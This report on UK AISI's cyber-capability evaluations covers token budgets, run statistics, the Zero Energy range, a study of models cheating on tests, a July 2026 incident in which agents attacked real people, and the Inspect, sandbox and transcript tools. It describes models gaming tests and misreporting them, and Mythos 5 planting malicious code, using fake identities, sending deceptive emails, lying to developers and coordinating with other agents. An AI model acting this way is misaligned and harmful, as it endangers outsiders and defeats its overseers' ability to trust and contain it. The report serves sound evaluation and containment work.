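GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy even though the developer's cyber safeguards were off, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A success shows that a model can break into the network, whereas a failure may only reflect the test setup. AISI describes even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

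### How the token budget changes the score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent working on a long task uses millions of them, and testers have to cap the total. This cap, called the token budget, can determine whether a model passes.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, using a median of 73.1 million tokens according to Help Net Security. A cap at that median would have stopped six runs before they finished, cutting the model's score from 100% to 50%. The drop might have been smaller if the model had known about the cap and used fewer tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI has used for some of its shorter cyber tasks, the model would very probably have scored zero.

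Several AISI studies in 2026 examined how token budgets affect results. One, with the security company Irregular, found that recent models' success rates on cyber tasks rose with the budget, so evaluators need large budgets to understand what these models can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges with 100 million tokens per run, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so its score depended on the budget as well as the model's ability.

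According to AISI, a later study, from the summer, found that raising the token cap changes agents' scores, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier of AI seems to advance. The apparent speed matters for policy because governments plan around trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November 2025. Both estimates cover tasks of limited length, and the February one is for a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If newer models are better at using a large budget, as seems likely, a trend measured at a small fixed budget will understate how fast they are improving.

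Large token budgets cost less than one might expect. According to The Decoder, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Time is often a tighter limit than money. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, which is long when the developer wants results within a week.

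The right token budget depends on the risk being tested. A tester worried about lone criminals can set it at what a lone criminal could afford, while one worried about hostile states should go far beyond that. It is better to report the score at several budgets. AISI does this for The Last Ones by plotting steps completed against tokens used, which lets a reader see whether a model had stalled or run out of budget.

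### Repeating runs and calculating the error

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat the task and report the share of runs that succeeded. With few runs, that share is a rough guide to the model's true success rate, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how rough. If p is the share of successes in n runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

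(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a model succeeds in six runs out of ten, so p is 0.6. The interval is centered on 57% and extends 26 points either way, from about 31% to 83%. The model might fail most of the time or succeed in more than four runs out of five. A second model that succeeded in eight runs out of ten would look better, but with so few runs the difference could easily be luck.

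The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (an interval of about 76% to 100%), and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs (about 74% to 100%). Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. Leaving out that run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would lower the interval to between 65% and 99%, which would not change the conclusion.

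These success rates can't separate the two Astra models. Speed and cost can. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these medians:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

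The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Many headlines gave its time as five hours, but that was its fastest run of 12, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a fairer figure because the fastest run is a poor predictor of how long another run would take.

Most evaluations use many tasks, which makes the margin of error harder to calculate. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks ten times each and succeeds in 60% of the runs. A tester who treats these as 200 independent runs will report a margin of error of about seven points. But a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so the tester learns less from ten runs of one task than from single runs of ten tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 200 runs contain only as much information as 36 independent ones, and the correct margin is about 16 points.

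AISI built a statistical method called HiBayES, short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling, for results with this layered structure. In a hierarchical model, a run's chance of success depends on the AI model's general ability, the subject area and the difficulty of the particular task. HiBayES estimates all three together and gives a range of plausible values for each.

A hierarchical estimate helps most when there are few runs. If a model solves a new task in two runs out of two, the raw success rate is 100%, but two runs are too few to trust that figure. If the same model solves about 60% of similar tasks, the hierarchical estimate will fall between 60% and 100%, and will move towards the task's own results as more runs come in. The drawback is that the method assumes the tasks are similar, so it pulls the estimate for an unusual task towards the average, even though that task may be the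 dangerous one.

HiBayES could add little to the analysis of Zero Energy, which is a single network. Twelve runs show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network, but almost nothing about how its success would vary from one company's network to another, which testers could learn only by building more ranges.

Testers also have to decide how many runs to do, and using a fixed number wastes money. To estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs about 93 runs if the true rate is near 50%, but only about 25 if it is near 95%. With GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 93 runs would cost roughly $40,000.

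AISI's optstop tool checks evaluation results as they come in. According to AISI, it keeps running tasks where the uncertainty is high and stops running those where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The money saved on tasks that are easy or hopeless for the model can pay for more runs of the tasks in between.

Deciding when to stop by watching the results can also mislead a tester. A tester who stops as soon as the score passes some target will report too many passes, because random variation will briefly push some scores above it. Stopping when the uncertainty interval is narrow enough, whether the score is good or bad, avoids most of this problem. This approach still needs a minimum number of runs, since a short lucky streak can make the results look very stable.

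### Scoring and reading transcripts

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Multiple-choice questions are also easy to score, but they show less of what a model knows than open questions do. For open questions, AISI has specialists write a marking guide, which another language model uses to grade the answers. AISI staff then check those grades against marks from human experts, because a grader that is too generous to long, confident answers would raise the scores of the models that write them.

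The transcripts of the Zero Energy runs show that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before, and it may be the most important observation of the test. A pass mark alone would not have shown whether a model was reciting known methods or doing its own research.

A single run can exceed 70 million tokens, so it is hard to read transcripts in full. AISI has written software that helps people find the parts worth reading, and also uses language models to search transcripts. Staff still review transcripts by hand for the capability results AISI publishes, largely to check whether the models cheated.

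### When models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In a cyber test, for example, a model is allowed to hack only the target. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Models cheated by searching the internet for the solution, attacking other systems (including the one they were running on), and probing the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

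The study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks without prompting them to cheat. Another language model then reviewed the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases people had already identified. Because the monitor still misses some attempts, the cheating rates are minimum estimates.

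*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model. The table below adds 95% Wilson intervals calculated from those figures.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
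| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three models in the middle could be chance. The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 475 runs presumably include repeats of the same tasks. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks how developers train their models matters more.

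When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models often mentioned the action but described it as allowed. A tester who relied on their answers would still have missed much of the cheating.

The reasoning that models write as they work was a little more revealing, but it often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In some cases a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. AISI had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part because it lacked full access to their reasoning, which is one practical drawback of testing closed models on the developer's terms.

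To see how cheating distorts a score, suppose a model solves a task honestly in 40 runs out of 100, gets the flag by cheating in 12, and fails in 48. If the tester doesn't notice the cheating, the score is 52%. Counting the 12 runs as failures gives 40%, which may be too low, since the model might have solved some of them honestly. Leaving them out gives 45%, but that is fair only if the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. Testers can't calculate the right score from these runs, so they have to close the loophole and run the task again.

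That takes time, which is scarce before a release. AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation, and that in the worst case it can invalidate an evaluation. AISI also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in its own published capability results. This claim has some weight because people read the transcripts, but they could still miss well-hidden cheating.

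Faulty tests make the problem worse. In one case AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model under test kept looking for another way. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. Testers can avoid some of this by checking beforehand that each task has a solution.

### What the Zero Energy result does not show

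The mistake on Zero Energy instead made the task easier. A network misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The models had no login details, but AISI says they began from "a position of assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold inside. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network once inside, but only weak evidence that they can break in.

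The error matters less for comparing the models. As long as all three had the same unintended advantage, it can't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, only automated protection on its computers. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours, which would give an alert team a good deal of time to spot it. Most companies don't have a team watching around the clock, but the test can't show how the model would fare against one that does. It also didn't cover whether the model could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage once it had control.

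The disabled safeguards limit the finding in another way. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. According to Thesis9, the company then launched it with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists. A member of the public making the same request should therefore get much less help, though how much less depends on how well the safeguards work.

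A model's safeguards also do nothing to prevent misuse of other models. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with similar cyber abilities during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to train its safeguards away, so results from tests without safeguards are more useful for planning ahead.

Smaller differences from a real network made the attack easier in some ways and harder in others. It was easier because the computers lacked the latest security updates and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users, which left fewer weak points to exploit but also less to search. Internet access was off, a precaution that an AISI test in July had shown to be wise. No human expert helped the models,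 though one might in a real attack.

Haigh wrote that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. That judgement rests as much on what the NCSC knows about how secure those networks are as on the test, since many of them are less secure than Zero Energy.

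AISI plans to correct the starting position in the next version of the range. Some runs will begin outside the network and others inside it, so that testers can separately measure how well a model breaks in and what it can do once inside. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would show whether OpenAI's models are unusual.

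## Containing the models under test

The agents that AISI tested on Zero Energy in November 2026 had no internet access. In an AISI test the previous July, some agents with internet access used it to target real people.

The features that make a test of dangerous abilities realistic also make it risky. An agent with tools can run code, and with an internet connection it can use that code against strangers' computers. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack. They accept these risks to see what a real attacker could do with the model.

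The standard precaution is a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the sandboxing software that AISI has released. In March 2026, AISI also published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. But if testers give an agent an open internet connection, it can reach outside systems without breaking out.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations without being instructed to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

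In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two software developers for targets because of chance matches in its searches, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which could have spread the code to the project's users. The agent used fake online identities to vouch for the code and press for its approval, and sent the developers deceptive emails. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with another malicious version, claiming to have fixed a mistake.

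The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's agent opened accounts with outside internet companies to host tools for attacking the range, iTnews reports, and that attack failed too.

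Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. The 95% Wilson intervals are 11–35% for Mythos 5 and roughly 1–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour. But the intervals assume independent runs, and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

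On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the activity only after the fact.

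AISI had recent warning of the danger, because four days before its test began, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's 35-page technical report on its own incident, but asks why AISI went ahead without better monitoring and internet controls. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

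Containment failed for different reasons elsewhere that summer. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Irregular, a private testing company, mistakenly connected an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI says the fictional target in one of Irregular's tests happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then attacked. A configuration check could have caught Irregular's error, but AISI had allowed its connection deliberately and had to change that decision.

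### Why the agents attacked real targets

AISI's first explanation was that the agents were persistently trying to solve a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task harder by leading the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the full explanation, because other agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

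It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. In reasoning quoted by Obsolete, the agent first ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table", then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation. It concluded that the consequences were real but continued the attack.

AISI investigated this by replaying the situation. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that adding this information did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often attacked even after agreeing that an attack would do harm.

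Its reasoning tended to justify the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. AISI never saw it make the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. Simple confusion would probably produce both kinds of error, so the pattern supports AISI's diagnosis of "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

Anthropic emphasised the test conditions more. According to Business Standard, it pointed out in August that the prompts set no specific limits on internet use and that the safeguards were off. In its analysis, published on 23 October, the same day as AISI's, it said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also accepted that the failures reflected wider problems with how the model behaved in evaluations.

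Anthropic's figures suggest that the permissive conditions only partly explain the attack. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models in similar conditions, according to Kumari. Each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often the model attacks strangers in general.

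AISI found that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations, and that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evidence fits a weakness shared by several models that was unusually strong in Mythos 5.

A testing institute can't contain an agent by telling it where the limits are. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's replays support that warning, since even a plain statement that the target was a real person made no difference.

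### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

In April 2026, three months before the incident, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI had taken steps to hide from the agent where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

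An agent that knows such things may leak them by including them in requests to outside services. In the experiment, the agent also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on the nature of its deployment and what it knew of AISI's work. This is a problem for testing because, as AISI points out, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do.

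Making tests look more like real life, the obvious remedy, creates a risk, because an agent that can't tell the two apart may take a real person for part of a test. Irregular had told the models in its tests that they had no internet access, which gave them good reason to think that everything they reached was simulated. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations from these test environments.

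The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model decided to stop, and Anthropic says it still went further than it should have. Testers can therefore make a simulation as convincing as they like only if the agent has no route to real systems.

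### The repairs and the pause

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would tighten control of internet access by requiring staff to justify each decision to grant it. It would monitor evaluations live, with software that can flag or block an agent's actions. It would also redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable agent may go beyond its task, and check that every task can be solved in the intended way.

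AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. The highest-risk cyber tests had stopped for about nine weeks. Other work continued, and AISI published its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

Nine weeks is a long time when developers release new models every month or two. Even if Anthropic had given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, AISI presumably could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on the model before its release on 1 September. The repairs also took up several AISI teams' time.

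AISI called the work completed by October a first phase, which covered "most" of its evaluation work but not all. It had also promised an independent review by METR, but in August the two were still settling its scope. AISI was also checking whether similar behaviour had gone unnoticed in earlier tests, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time of iTnews' report.

The British government has since widened AISI's role in containment. On 12 October it said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to respond to incidents involving agents. It also plans to amend its cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control, including reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

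### American guidance on incidents

On 16 October the US centre, CAISSI, published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises its ten practices.

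The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The rules may be explicit or implicit, so the definition can cover a case like AISI's, where nobody had written down that agents should not deceive strangers.

The agencies want operators to set up each test so that an agent has only the access its task requires and, where possible, runs on machines that are discarded after one use. The agent should connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. A list of approved addresses might not have been enough in July, because testers could reasonably have included GitHub as a source of tools. The gateway would also have had to let agents download from GitHub but not post to it.

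Operators should also have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. The agencies advise using AI for this only where an agent that strayed could not harm critical systems. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a test starts or resumes.

Operators can plant decoys called "canaries" in places an agent should never reach, which raise an alarm if the agent touches them. The agencies also want a policy for shutting an agent down if it does something unintended, or if a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. After an incident, operators should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and check that every layer of containment works before restarting.

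The last practices cover reporting. Besides meeting their legal duties, organisations should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near misses and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible. Such reporting may be the hardest practice to achieve without a law, because a company that reports a near miss admits to a failure that perhaps nobody else noticed. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

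### Realism against containment

Cutting off a model's internet access makes a test safer but may make the model look weaker than it is. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, because real attackers rely on the internet. Irregular has an interest in this argument, since it sells such tests and has its own mistake to explain. The argument still has some merit, because a model that can look up a newly published vulnerability during an attack may succeed where an offline model fails.

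Testers can recover some of that realism by stocking the sandbox with software and documentation beforehand, or by building imitation websites. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks show that researchers can study this behaviour without involving a real maintainer. Simulations are less useful for learning how real people would respond or what an agent might find on the open internet.

Testing models offline first makes sense. Two models broke into Zero Energy without internet access, so connecting them would have added risk and barely changed the main finding. A failure offline is harder to interpret, so a closely supervised internet connection may then be worth the risk if the answer matters enough.

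Outsiders can rarely inspect a testing facility, but they can ask how it works. Its staff should be able to say which outside addresses an agent can reach and who approved them. Someone should have the authority to stop a run, and the staff should have practised stopping one, as the Australian guidance recommends. They should also know how long their monitors take to detect an agent going out of bounds. AISI's response in July took an hour after the alert, but it was much less impressive when judged by how long detection took.

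Evaluators also need to record how they set up each run, because they may discover a fault months later and have to work out which runs it affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers ask whether an evaluator could tell them if a faulty configuration had affected their runs.

An outsider should also look for published reports of incidents and near misses, detailed enough for others to learn from. A facility that has never reported one may be well run or may have missed something. Anthropic contacted organisations that its models had broken into and found that two had not noticed.

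## Building testing software that others can use

Good testing software presents the tasks, runs the agent's commands, calculates the scores and automatically records how evaluators set up each run. Most of this work is the same whether the test covers chemistry or hacking. Yet UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this software from scratch.

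When institutes write their own testing software separately, they duplicate work and produce results that are hard to compare. Suppose two institutes put the same 100 questions to the same model, and one reports a score of 70% and the other 60%. The first may have allowed a second attempt, or the second may have marked correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the answer key. Unless the institutes use the same software, or at least read each other's code, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from their tests.

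AISI's solution is Inspect, an evaluation framework that it released for free in spring 2024. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped it would be "a building block for AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reported. J.J. Allaire, who had earlier worked on the statistics program RStudio, led its development as an AISI engineer, according to *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024). AISI came to use Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, Allaire said in a talk summarised in hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

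### A small test in Inspect

Every Inspect test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, shows how they fit together with a small test of cybersecurity advice.

The dataset is a table. Each row has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is the ideal answer or some guidance for marking. One row asks how to store passwords for a login system. Its target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. (Hashing scrambles a password so that nobody can easily recover it, and salt is random data that makes two identical passwords scramble differently.)

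The solver turns the input into an answer, here in two steps. The first adds an instruction telling the model that it is a security expert and should answer in a few words. The second sends the conversation to the model and adds the reply to it. Inspect passes a running record, called the task state, from each step to the next, so a tester can insert another step, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer, without rewriting the rest.

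The scorer receives the finished task state and the target. It asks a language model whether the answer agrees with the target, because "use bcrypt" is a reasonable answer that doesn't match the target word for word. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the grader. That is convenient for a trial run but a poor choice for a published result, since a model that gives a wrong answer may well mark it as right. The tester can name a different grader in the command that starts the run.

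Inspect then calculates the overall score and writes a log, which the tester can open in a browser to read individual answers. The tester can repeat the test on another model by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect works with more than 20 providers and can also run open-weight models on the tester's own machines.

### Turning the test into an agent task

An agent task also needs tools and a sandbox. In the documentation's capture-the-flag example, the solver is a loop in which the model issues a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then issues another command or submits an answer. The model has three attempts to submit the flag, and the conversation can't exceed 30 messages. The scorer doesn't need a second model because it only checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer.

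Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the program testing it. However, AISI warns that agents may in future try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

Another team that wants to reproduce the result needs something from each part of the test:

| Part | Its job in the flag test | What another team needs |
|---|---|---|
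| Dataset | Supplies the prompt, the files and the flag | The same version of the data |
| Solver | Runs the loop between model and sandbox | The agent's instructions, attempts and limits |
| Tools | Let the model run shell commands and Python code | The list of tools and their settings |
| Sandbox | Runs the commands in isolation | The files that define the simulated computer |
| Scorer | Looks for the flag in the answer | The scoring code and, where a model does the marking, its name and instructions |
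| Log | Records the run | The log itself, to find where two runs diverged |

A test's settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, can affect the result as much as the questions do. If a model has a 30% chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of finding it within three attempts. A team that repeated the test with only one attempt might wrongly conclude that the developer had made the model weaker.

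The other team also needs the exact version of the model and of Inspect. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases of Inspect in October 2026, and some of them could change a score. One fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the target was blank after being tidied up for comparison. Another changed the order in which some tests send text and images to the model, with a warning that their results might shift. A third fixed an undercount of the tokens used in certain calls, which matters when the result depends on a token budget. Before comparing a November score with a September one, a tester should check what changed in between or rerun the older model on the new version of Inspect.

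### Ready-made tests and their quality

AISI launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, in November 2024. It built the collection with the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the collection launched with dozens of tests on subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026.

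Most of these tests are public benchmarks, which are of limited use for finding a new model's most dangerous abilities. But evaluators can run a familiar benchmark before a testing exercise to check that they have set up a new model properly. If the score is far below what others have reported, the setup is probably at fault.

The collection has also had quality problems. In an autumn 2025 funding application, Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, summarised detailed complaints from six staff at AISI and two at the US centre. Some tests crashed. Others failed without warning, for example because of misconfigured tools or because a model had gamed the scoring. Some stopped working when Hugging Face released a new version of the software that many of the tests use to load data.

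Users responded by checking the tests themselves, which duplicated work that a shared collection should save. Arcadia Impact traces many of the problems to the original researchers, who wrote their benchmarks for other purposes and had little incentive to make them reliable enough for a pre-release test. The number of tests in the collection is therefore a poor guide to its value. An institute that bases a decision on one of these tests should still read the code and some of the transcripts.

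### Sandboxes and cyber tests

AISI built its own sandboxing software because the existing products were too restrictive for agents. Some ran an agent's Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit AISI released in August 2025 offers three levels of complexity and security. Docker Compose runs the agent's commands in containers, which are light and quick to start but share the host computer's operating system. The Kubernetes plugin manages many containers at once, so it can simulate larger environments. The Proxmox plugin uses virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and AISI recommends it for high-risk tests.

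Under the accompanying guidance, testers should decide separately which tools the agent may use, how hard it should be to break out into the host computer, and what the agent can reach over a network. Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for weak protection in another. In the July 2026 incident, AISI was running its agents in virtual machines but had deliberately left them connected to the internet.

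Inspect's sandboxes became stricter in October 2026. By default, an agent in a Docker sandbox can no longer write to folders on the host computer. Another fix stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript and the checks on their output. Because the software is shared, weaknesses like these may affect every institute that uses it, but one fix also protects everyone who installs the update.

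Cyber tests need much more preparation than questions do, and UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes a package that standardises this work. A developer fills in two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the computers it needs, instead of writing new setup code for each test. The developer can then produce variants, such as the same network with a different prompt. The package also encourages developers to check that each task is solvable, which would help prevent the kind of faulty test that led an agent to look for a way into AISI's own systems. AISI has used the package for tests ranging from simple capture-the-flag challenges to simulated infrastructure networks.

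### Software for reading transcripts

AISI worked with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, on Inspect Scout, a program that helps evaluators search long transcripts. A Scout user writes a scanner, which either searches transcripts for a fixed pattern or has a language model answer a question about each one. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner can look for refusals, misconfigured environments and signs that a model detected it was being tested. Scout can also compare a scanner's findings with human labels and read transcripts from several programs other than Inspect.

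American evaluators had also tested too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, so they used Inspect to build a system in which language models searched the transcripts for cheating. NIST says its staff also worked with Scout's developers to design its features.

A scanner can find a suspicious episode, but a reviewer may still not understand how the whole run unfolded. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, which builds on Scout and lays out a run on a single timeline. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) applies the tool to a test in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper. The main agent delegated work to other agents 79 times. That work produced 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's messages would have missed most of what happened.

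The timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and producing the manuscript, and did little to develop hypotheses in a sustained way. This was a single run, so it illustrates the tool but is weak evidence of how well the model does research in general.

Transect's labels come from language models acting as judges. As in statistics, an analyst who is free to choose the judge, the categories and the unit of analysis can keep adjusting them until something interesting appears. Transect reduces that freedom by having analysts define the categories in a file that they reuse for every test of the same type. It can also ask one model repeatedly, or several models once each, and it records each answer. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges doesn't make a label correct. Checking a label requires comparing it with something more reliable,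 usually an expert's judgement.

To let others check such an analysis, an institute has to keep the original transcripts, a record of which runs it chose, the category definitions, the judges' settings and any code it wrote. It should also keep the labels, since the judges may assign different ones if run again.

### The Engineering Playbook

Even with all these tools, a new institute would need computers, accounts with AI companies and a secure place to work. AISI's Engineering Playbook describes this wider infrastructure in five layers.

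| Layer | The problem | What the layer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Results are hard to repeat or compare | A common framework for tests, namely Inspect |
| Isolate | An agent's code may do damage | Sandboxes matched to the risk of the work |
| Connect | Many researchers send requests to many AI companies | A central route for those requests, with an audit trail and cost control |
| Run | Researchers need machines, data and computing power | A shared research platform |
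| Scale | The largest open-weight models need far more than an ordinary machine | A way to run them on a supercomputer |

The Connect layer lets the institute cap spending by giving it a central route to models. AISI paid about $85 for a long run with Claude Opus, so a mistake that started 500 unnecessary runs at that price would cost more than $40,000. The central route also gives investigators one place to check what each model received.

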